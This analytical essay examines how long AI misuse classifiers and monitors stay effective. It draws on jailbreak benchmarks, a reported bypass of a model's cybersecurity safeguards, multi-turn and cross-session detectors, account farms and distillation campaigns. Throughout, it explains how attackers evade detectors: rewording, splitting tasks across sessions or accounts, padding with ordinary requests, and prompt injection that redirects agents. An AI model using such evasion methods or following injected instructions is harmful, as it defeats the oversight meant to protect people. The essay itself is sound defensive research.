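Early spam filters failed because they counted words without understanding them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found the same weakness in several products sold or given away as AI safeguards. Its test set, BELLS, has 990 plain requests ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. The study compared five specialised detectors with general chat models that were simply asked whether each request was harmful.

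| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
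| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

(The paper's summary table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The order here follows its breakdown by type of harm.)

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request when they were made directly. It had learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks, so an attacker using an unfamiliar style would easily evade it. NeMo, which did best among the specialised products, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

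GPT-4 may have had an advantage because Mariaccia and colleagues used it for the first sorting of the requests. However, people checked the harmful and borderline ones, and they tested GPT-4 on a separate set. BELLS also covers only single requests, not replies, and the models in it are now old. Anthropic's classifiers were not available for testing.

A general model isn't always better than a specialized one. OpenAI compared the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking with a small model it had trained to apply written policies, using two public collections of moderation examples. The small model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the first collection (82.9% to 79.8%) and a lower one on the second (79.9% to 81.0%). Anthropic's classifiers combine the two approaches, since they are general language models with extra training for one job.

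Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests they had separately classified as harmful, at rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large. A second check can therefore catch many harmful requests that the first misses, even if both use the same model.

### Fable 5 in its first months

The first publicly known bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards came within three days of the model's release, and the repair took about two and a half weeks more. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. On 30 June it announced a retrained classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

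The bypass seems to have been minor. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every other model it tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

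Anthropic says the attack got only as far as the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers are deliberately set to block. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a small gap will usually reach only these requests. Dalvi's adjusted spam filter took a similar precaution, becoming more likely to flag messages just below the old threshold. A wide margin lets a classifier decay further before anything dangerous gets through, but it makes the model less useful to ordinary users. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. As paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the two are the same model with different safeguards, and the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

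The companies' system cards include a few more measurements. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Fable 5's classifiers kept recognising the tests and passing them to Opus 4.8. That implies high recall on undisguised tasks. OpenAI's figures, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), show GPT-6 Astra refusing 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, although SecureBio's biology questions showed the opposite. These gains came from replacing one system with another, much like the gains banks made by maintaining theirs, so they don't measure how fast the old system was getting worse.

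### Reasons to expect slower decay than in spam

A spammer can reword most of an advertisement and still sell the product, but someone who wants to make a weapon needs accurate instructions. These have to appear in the reply in some usable form, which gives a classifier a chance to detect them. Disguising the instructions also tends to make them less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions in two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They worry about the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

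An attacker's failures also add up over a long project. The most successful attacker in Sharma and colleagues' study got detailed answers to six questions in ten. If each step of a process had the same 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and people can look up what the model won't tell them. Still, spammers didn't have this problem, because each message that got through could make a sale by itself.

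This argument applies well to weapons but poorly to hacking. A list of a program's flaws looks the same whether the reader plans to fix them or exploit them, so an attacker may have nothing to disguise. The argument also doesn't help when someone spreads a harmful project over many sessions that each look innocent.

The other reason for optimism is that a language model reads meaning, so changing the surface of a request should matter less. BELLS supports this, and so does Sharma and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers caught more at the same false positive rate, as did classifiers trained on more examples or more varied ones. Companies can therefore use each new generation of models to build better detectors, whereas the makers of word-counting filters couldn't improve them this way. But the tests used known attacks, so they show how widely a classifier can generalise at one moment,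 which is related to how long it will last but isn't the same thing.

### Reasons to expect faster decay

An attacker can find out within seconds whether a request got through. Fable 5 even notifies users when it has passed them to a weaker model. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed about 25,000 test messages to find a way past a naive Bayes filter. Anthropic's paid attackers made about 53,000 attempts for each serious hole they found in the 2025 design, and 198,000 for the single hole they found in the 2026 system. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's many attackers worked separately and repeated one another's failures. But they suggest that a modern classifier takes only several times as many attempts to beat as the spam filter did. Attackers can also make these attempts quickly. On the 2026 system they averaged nearly two a minute, and the one who succeeded needed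 30 hours.

However, an attacker learns only that a reply arrived, not whether it is correct. A spammer can see whether orders come in, but an amateur with instructions for a nerve agent cannot tell whether the chemistry is right. Anthropic's testers had more help than a real attacker would, since the company told them how the prototype worked and which of their answers had passed. Real attackers can also lose their accounts while they try. Still, experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, and those tools will get better.

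Rewording a request takes almost no effort now that a language model can produce a hundred versions of it, and some of Anthropic's testers used other models this way. But defenders can do the same. Anthropic's training data already includes paraphrases and translations of its examples, and Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of variation improved the classifiers. Easy rewording probably does much more harm to detectors that look for known patterns than to Anthropic's classifiers.

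New abilities are harder to deal with, because a classifier trained from written rules covers only the misuse that the rule writers thought of, and models keep gaining abilities that nobody needed a rule for before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from Anthropic's system card in which graders estimated that reproducing teams' biology work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the exercise is little more than a warning about the trend. Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers only in a chatbot, and people now use models as agents for long tasks.

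Companies can change a classifier's rules quickly. Anthropic revised Fable's cybersecurity classifier in June and its biology classifier in August. In September it adjusted the rules again for Fable 5.1, which has more freedom to look for software flaws, according to the model's system card. For the most dangerous abilities, the companies also restrict who has access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations must apply to use the less restricted Mythos, and OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

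On this evidence, a company should expect to retrain a cybersecurity classifier within weeks of releasing a model. Weapons classifiers probably last longer, perhaps several months against most attackers, but companies replace them too often for anyone to be sure.

### When attackers can download another model

Just as chip cards pushed some thieves towards online fraud, a good classifier may push people towards models whose use nobody screens. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for anyone to download, and no AI company's classifier checks the requests of someone who runs it on their own computer.

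These models have already caught up on some tasks. When Anthropic checked Amazon's report, it tested Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, among others. Kimi could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration of an exploit. These were routine tasks, though, and open-weight models may lag well behind on harder ones.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how much a long-lasting classifier is worth. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its classifier lasts *T* months, and an open-weight model gains the same ability after *L* months. The classifier keeps attackers from using that ability for *T* or *L* months, whichever is shorter. If *L* is six months, a classifier that lasts a year protects the ability for no longer than one that lasts six months. By then, though, the company will probably have released a stronger model with new abilities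 to protect, and both periods start again for those abilities.

Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks measures each one against the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The rules for Fable 5 similarly aim to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. This kind of concept drift occurs without any attacker causing it. As other models improve, a request the classifier was right to block in June may be one it should allow by December.

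Nobody knows how many people switch. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and companies that rent out access to them may do their own screening. Many offenders will stay with the familiar product, just as some spammers kept using tricks for years after filters could recognise them. Skilled people are the most likely to leave, since they can set up a model themselves, and they would have been the first to find a way past the classifier. If they leave, the classifier will seem to last longer, because it was best at stopping the attackers who remain.

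## Choosing between message, conversation and account signals

How long a detector stays effective depends partly on the data it uses. An AI company can judge a single request or reply, a whole conversation, or all of an account's activity since it was opened.

| Signal | What it can show | What it costs | How an attacker can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One request or reply | Little, since the system reads each text once and can block a reply before the user sees it | Reword the request |
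| Conversation | The order of requests, earlier refusals, and any drift towards a forbidden subject | The system has to reread the conversation or keep a running record of it | Start a new conversation |
| Account | Past conversations, payments, devices and flags | The company has to store and search the history, and often learns of a problem later | Open another account |

Like the makers of early spam filters, Facebook found that attackers can easily change their wording. Two of its papers, published ten years apart, describe how it came to rely less on content.

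### Signals that are expensive to change

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla describe an attack by phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords. The phishers sent links from stolen accounts under predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those subject lines, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then added signals that had little to do with the wording, such as the sender's internet address and whether recipients marked the message as spam. The phishers would have needed networks of infected computers around the world to continue, and this attack ended.

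Ordinary machine learning picks whichever signals most improve accuracy. Stein and colleagues also considered how hard each signal would be for an attacker to change, as Dalvi's spam game did in theory. They valued speed too, preferring a classifier with 2% false positives today, when an attack has reached 1,000 people, to one with 1% tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. Even the signals that were hard to change became less reliable in some cases. Phishers learned to log in to stolen accounts through other people's computers, and malicious software on a victim's own machine has the same IP address as the victim.

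History also takes time to collect. Facebook was checking 25 billion actions a day, and many of the checks had to finish within 50 milliseconds, so it could not look through a user's whole past each time. Instead, it kept three kinds of running record. Simple counters, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, were ready within 15 milliseconds. More complex summaries of addresses and links took 5 to 10 seconds, and totals across a day's activity could be a day old. Rules could combine several kinds of signal. One example rule sent a message to the spam folder only if it contained a bad-looking link and the sender looked like a fake account.

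By 2021 Facebook had gone much further, with a system that judges an account by its neighbours' details instead of its own (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, *Deep Entity Classification*, 2021). A spammer can control how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send. The system usually looks two steps out from an account, to friends and friends of friends, and also to groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. For each measurement, it samples up to 50 neighbours and summarises their details as averages, percentiles and similar figures, producing more than 20,000 figures for each account.

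Xu and colleagues left out the account's own details because these tended to dominate the model's predictions. In one experiment, a model relied so heavily on whether people posted links that it classed almost everyone who did as abusive.

The researchers tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. A model that used about a hundred facts about each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. The neighbour-based system reached it with 22% recall, and with 50% recall after a change in the training method. The neighbour data may not explain the whole improvement, since the two kinds of model were also trained on different labels. In a month of live use, precision stayed above 97%. The researchers estimate that the system reduced the abusive share of active accounts that month by 27%, to 3.8% from the 5.2% it would otherwise have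 been. The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing the abusive accounts saved more than that.

Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. It had no reports of anyone adapting to this one in more than two years of use, and neither precision nor recall fell noticeably during the month they were measured. A month is short, and a company may never hear about attackers who evade its detector. Still, the contrast with the earlier detectors is large. In *SocialWatch*, Microsoft researchers Huang, Xie and colleagues similarly describe social connections as hard to mimic.

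### What an AI company has instead of friends

Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't have friends there, so an AI company can't use friend connections, Facebook's best signal. Shared devices, payment cards and internet addresses connect some accounts, but they help mainly against operators who run many accounts. For a single account, most of the evidence is its history of requests and replies. This content is easy to produce, but a user can't take back a request that the company has already recorded.

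A series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does, as in Anthropic's case of the web-scraping scripts and the leaked camera passwords. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that detectors that check one prompt at a time tend to miss misuse split across several prompts, while detectors that keep a history show promise. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that keeping a history works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person.

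Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, argues for judging one user's session at a time. Lee says a single request is "almost information-free in isolation", while a record of the whole account makes it hard to see when an attack begins. A session also shows whether refusals are accumulating and whether requests are evenly spaced, as a script's tend to be. Lee's data are simulated, so they can't show which unit works best on real users. The claim about single requests also seems too strong for some kinds of misuse. It fits people who copy a model by collecting millions of individually innocent answers, but one plain request for help with a nerve agent is informative on its own.

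### Following a conversation turn by turn

The simplest way to judge a conversation is to run a classifier on all of it after every message, but this takes much more compute as the conversation grows. For a conversation of 70 messages of equal length, starting again from the beginning each time means processing 1 + 2 + … + 70, or 2,485 messages, compared with 70 if each message is processed only once.

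DeepContext keeps a running record of fixed size instead. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, explain how it works; they belong to Highflame, the company that develops it. A small language model turns each new user message into a list of numbers, *e*. A second network uses *e* to update the record, *h*, which is a list of 2,048 numbers:

*h*(new) = (1 − *z*) × *h*(old) + *z* × *c*

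Here the network computes *c*, a proposed new record, from the message and the old record. It also computes *z*, a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the record. Where *z* is close to 0, the old value stays almost unchanged, so a suspicious question from ten messages ago can still affect the result. A final classifier takes both *h* and *e* as input, so it can catch an openly harmful request in the first message as well as a slow drift toward harm.

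The test set had 210 conversations in which someone tried to get past a model's safeguards over several messages, and 800 harmless ones.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 83% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 42% | 51% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 62% | 11% | 19% |

DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per message and raised its first flag after about four turns on average. Its figures imply that it wrongly flagged around 28 of the 800 harmless conversations (3.5%). Albrethsen and colleagues noticed that some of these mistakes involved complicated technical instructions.

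More history did not always help the other detectors. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 42% when it read entire conversations and 51% when it read only the last five turns, perhaps because harmless early turns diluted the later ones. So a company can't turn a message classifier into a good conversation classifier just by giving it more text.

DeepContext's lead over its rivals is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The researchers drew some test conversations from the same collections as their training data, though not the same conversations, and as far as we know the rival products had no such advantage. The harmful and harmless conversations also came mostly from different collections, and the harmful ones were longer, with a median of seven turns against four. A detector could use these differences to tell the two groups apart without recognising intent, just as one of Martins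 da Cruz and Cormack's spam filters learned to sort messages by date.

### Adding up what a user has obtained

A record of one conversation doesn't help once the user opens another. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this matters, using nine models and two kinds of harm, phishing and a homemade incendiary weapon. An attempt counted as successful if it obtained at least half the items on a scoring list. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole request was in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were not noticeably more vulnerable to the last approach.

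Magnet, the detector they propose, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, where a capability is something the model produces that a person could use later. After every session, a language model reads the AI's replies, but not the user's requests, and marks each capability on the list with a 1 if the replies provided it and a 0 if they did not. The user's inventory has a 1 wherever any session had a 1:

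*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, and a user's four sessions score 1000, 0000, 1010 and 0100. The inventory is then 1110, or three of the four capabilities. If the threshold is 75%, the system flags this user, even though no single session provided more than two of them. Repeating a session doesn't change the inventory, and neither does a harmless session, which adds only zeros. A reviewer can also see why the system raised the flag, which Facebook's neighbour-based system doesn't allow.

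Isak and Dressman compared the inventory with two simpler detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone. The other searched the user's whole history for the 20 messages most similar to the listed capabilities and had a language model judge them together. All three used the same list and language model.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
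| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory (Magnet) | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(The inventory's precision is calculated from its recall and F1 score.)

Looking across sessions raised recall by 27 points, and the inventory added three more. If about half of the scenarios were attacks, those three points represent about five attacks, so the study gives much better evidence for keeping a history than for keeping it as an inventory.

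The inventory did hold up better in one test of robustness. Repeating one session's messages 25 times cut the compressed history's recall from 59% to 43%, apparently because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results with fewer copies were erratic, though, and with 15 the compressed history had higher recall than Magnet, 71% to 62%. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of padding with harmless sessions. Its introduction says padding weakens the compressed detector, but its results section says it made little difference to any of the detectors.

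Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, so a new kind of misuse would leave the inventory empty. The tests covered only two kinds of harm and assumed an attacker who used a single account and did not try to adapt to the detector. Isak and Dressman acknowledge these limits and describe the work as an early step.

Honest people who use the model a lot could be a bigger problem, because a permanent inventory can only grow. Suppose each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of providing each of the four capabilities in the example. After 20 sessions, a user has about a 2% chance of reaching at least three of the four. After 200 sessions, the chance is about 91%. Real sessions aren't independent and the 1% is invented, but a company that kept inventories for years would still see honest users accumulate capabilities. It could let old entries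 expire, but it would then miss attackers who are willing to wait.

### Whether the flag comes in time

The Magnet tests measured whether a detector flagged an attack, but not when. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also tested timing. Its benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A detector gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window.

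The table shows results for four of the 17 tested set-ups on tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking parts. Each set-up was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be far too high for most real services.

| What the detector judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
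| What the tasks add up to, given the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

History raised recall here too, though by less than in the Magnet study. Even the best detector raised its first flag inside the window only half the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average.

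Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, but an early flag isn't necessarily a mistake for a company that screens users. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of these flags and found only one with nothing harmful before it. Many fell on preparatory steps. The second detector in the table often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, and it did about as well as the third once the researchers adjusted for this. An early flag is useful if the company responds by watching the account more closely, but the company needs to be surer that harm is coming before it cuts the user off.

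The tests were synthetic, which weakens the evidence. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their tool use, and other language models marked where the harm began. The attackers in the main tests also didn't adapt to the detectors.

### Stated intent or accumulated capability

DeepContext tracks what users ask for, while Magnet counts what they receive. Isak and Dressman argue that an intent detector is easy to mislead because anybody can claim to be a student with a class project. Disguising the output is much harder, since that is what the attacker wants. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguised answers tend to be less accurate, which supports this argument, at least for weapons. Within a single account, the content of the replies may be the closest thing an AI company has to Facebook's hard-to-fake signals.

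Replies are also better evidence when the user is not the attacker. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. Pramod and colleagues found that a detector that judged the purpose of the whole conversation did barely better than chance on these cases, while one that judged the agent's actions ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one about 98% of the time. But an account-level inventory could wrongly count the result against the victim whose account the agent was using.

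A more basic drawback of counting capabilities to screen users is that a capability enters the inventory only after the model has provided it. In the four-part example, the user already has three parts when the system flags them. Someone who asks for a weapon ten times and is refused each time has an inventory of 0000, though the company would surely want to know about that person.

The studies' labels tend to hide this problem. Isak and Dressman's harmless examples appear to include failed attacks. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where harm would have begun, and counted any flag on them as a false positive. With most of the models they tried, detectors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. That error rate is high for a system meant to stop harmful actions, but many of the flags would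 be correct if the system were meant to find people who intend harm.

Dual-use work is a problem for an inventory too. A security trainer who writes fake phishing emails to test employees could fill the phishing list within a week. To tell the trainer from a criminal, the AI company has to fall back on weak evidence such as stated reasons, the rest of the account's activity, and perhaps proof of employment.

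Isak and Dressman recommend scoring intent and capability separately, with a threshold for each. This seems right because the two scores bear on different decisions. A nearly complete inventory is a good reason to withhold the missing part from anyone, but not to ban someone unless their requests also suggest a harmful purpose. Repeated attempts to get forbidden help can justify a closer look at an account even if the model refused every time.

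## Dealing with many accounts, returning users and identity checks

An account's history describes a person only if that person has no other accounts and nobody else uses this one. Someone who spreads a project over ten accounts leaves little history on each, and someone who is banned can open a new account with no history. Social networks and email providers have dealt with both problems for years. Researchers bought new accounts to learn their price and found that they were cheap.

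### What a new account costs

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). The median price was four cents. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days, mostly from stock. A typical account was a month old when sold, and one seller's were nearly a year old. Buyers valued age because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before it suspended an older account. In busy months, these sellers registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

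Twitter's sign-up checks raised the price of accounts but didn't make them scarce. Email confirmation raised the average price from $30 to $47 per thousand. CAPTCHAs stopped 92% of account sellers' attempts, but the sellers kept trying. Twitter also limited repeated registrations from one IP address, so sellers used many addresses, probably those of other people's infected computers.

The researchers estimated how many by a method that biologists use to count fish. They took a batch of accounts that one seller had registered within a day, split it in two, and counted the addresses that appeared in both halves. If the halves contain *m* and *c* addresses and share *r* of them, the estimated total is

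*N* = (*m* + 1)(*c* + 1) / (*r* + 1) − 1

For example, if each half contained 500 addresses and 10 appeared in both, the seller would have an estimated 22,800 or so addresses. The largest estimate from real data was close to that, at 21,798 on a single day.

The purchased accounts also served as labelled examples. Each seller's software left patterns in the account names and in how the sign-up form was filled in, and a classifier built on these patterns found several million more accounts. Twitter suspended 95% of the sellers' accounts. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 new accounts, and 90% were unusable when delivered. Two weeks later the figure was 54%, and prices had barely changed. The classifier had an advantage because it was applied to past registrations, which the sellers could no longer change. Thomas and colleagues did not expect the same patterns to work against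 sellers who knew about them.

Google asked more of new users than Twitter did and could require them to receive a code by phone. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, found phone-verified Google accounts on sale for $85 to $500 per thousand. They bought 2,217, all of which worked, and Google disabled 68% of them within a month. But prices fell by 30–40% during the study as sellers found internet phone services that gave out numbers almost free. Prices rose again when Google blocked or restricted those numbers in January. By April, the carrier that sellers had abused most supplied the numbers for only 12% of a new batch of accounts, down from 80%, and some sellers had moved to services the researchers hadn't seen before.

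That price record is useful because a company can't easily count the fake accounts it misses, but it can see what they sell for. A falling price suggests that one of its barriers has stopped working. AI companies could buy accounts to track prices in the same way.

### Bulk accounts at AI companies

The largest known account networks at AI companies have been used for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The companies used proxy services, which resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the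 distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic then accused people linked to Alibaba of a larger operation. Its letter of 10 June to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put the total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The periods overlap and the figures are hard to reconcile. They also present different detection problems. The letter's figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many honest users exceed, while the peak in the September report averages more than 800, which a simple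 volume limit should catch.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Chen and Zhang (2026) also got no answer from the company for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers. Responding to similar American accusations against Moonshot, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson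 Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The evidence against each company comes mainly from Anthropic's records, although Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of the February findings. How quickly the users returned matters more here than who they were. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

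Most customers of the resale market are ordinary users, not rival AI laboratories. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes students, professors, hobbyists and programmers who use "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward their requests to Claude. These typically charge 70–90% less than Anthropic. Operators can afford this partly because they split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers and partly because they cheat their customers. In an audit of 17 such services that Qian cites, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scores 84%. Chinese developers also say that operators sell logs of customers' conversations, though Qian could not confirm how common this is.

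Resale makes an account's history misleading. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An inventory like Magnet's would have combined all their work and attributed it to one person. A single customer's requests may also be spread over many accounts in the reseller's pool.

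Some people whose requests reach Claude don't know they are using it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six requests per account per day.

### Linking accounts to one operator

Linkage means finding that several accounts belong to one operator. A company compares the payment cards, devices, network addresses and hours of activity behind its accounts and looks for matches. How much a match proves depends on how often strangers share that detail. A family may share a card, but a mobile phone company can put thousands of customers behind one network address. Thomas and colleagues found a few such addresses from which thousands of legitimate users had joined Twitter.

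A made-up example shows why companies combine signals. Suppose that one pair of accounts in a million has the same operator, and that a shared card is 500,000 times as common among those pairs as among other pairs. The odds that two accounts with the same card have the same operator are then about 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. Suppose also that a shared network address is only 100 times as common among pairs with the same operator. A shared address alone gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If two accounts share both, and the signals are independent, the odds rise to about 50 to 1, a probability of 98%.

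The timing of requests can be as useful as a payment card for linking accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. In the Alibaba case, every request contained the same prompt.

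Accounts are much harder to link when their operator spends more on keeping them separate. Twitter sometimes suspended accounts that had never posted, because they resembled accounts caught spamming. It eventually suspended 57% of the unused accounts the researchers bought from small sellers on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, but only 5% of those bought from web shops, which had far more network addresses. The first pool in the Alibaba case also used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

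When linkage works, a company can remove a whole pool of accounts together and recognise some of its replacements. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. But linkage often identifies the reseller and not the customer. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which had apparently used the same suppliers. The account with the virus research shared login proxies with a banned account farm. Such a link is good evidence that someone is reselling Claude, which is itself a reason for a ban, but it doesn't show much about what any of the customers intended.

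### Looking for groups in the requests themselves

If an operator hides every card, device and address that their accounts share, the company still has the requests. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the independent researcher Khilar (2026) tested in October whether the requests alone are enough. Khilar used WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, treated each scrambled network address as an account, and replaced 50 of these accounts with invented ones that worked together. The invented accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week in total, and none sent more than a typical user.

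The monitor summarises the topics of each account's requests as a list of numbers and compares it with traffic from the previous four weeks. The difference, *y*, shows how the account departs from normal. The most robust version of the monitor then removes whatever drift all accounts have in common and measures how far two accounts, *a* and *b*, depart in the same direction:

similarity = (*y*ₐ · *y*ᵦ) / (|*y*ₐ| × |*y*ᵦ|)

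Two accounts that favor the same unusual topics score close to 1, and unrelated accounts score around 0. The monitor finds the most strongly correlated group of accounts, scores how concentrated the group's topics are, and raises an alarm if that concentration score is higher than nearly all the scores from past weeks.

Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the simple campaigns, which copied their requests from a collection of maths problems. One would expect this, since no single account did anything odd. Khilar then froze the group monitors and ran them on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design them. They caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, and false alarms occurred in about 2% of weeks.

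When ordinary requests made up half of the traffic from each colluding account, two of the three main group monitors caught nothing. The third, which compares directions, still caught 50–96%, depending on the set-up, because ordinary requests make an account's departure from normal smaller without changing its direction. No monitor reliably caught a campaign whose requests were chosen to resemble real users' as closely as possible, but this disguise made the answers less useful for training. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected, the campaigns that escaped every monitor improved its maths score by at most 42% as much as the simple campaign did. This comparison used only one small model and one maths test.

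These results come from small populations in which the colluders were 14–50% of all accounts. When they were 2.5% or fewer, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended 1%. At an AI company, the colluders' share would usually be well below 2.5%. The 25,000 accounts alleged in June would be 2.5% of one million, and Anthropic banned more than 11 million accounts in half a year. A company could raise the share by searching only part of its traffic, such as recently opened business accounts. This kind of monitor would still miss one person with ten accounts.

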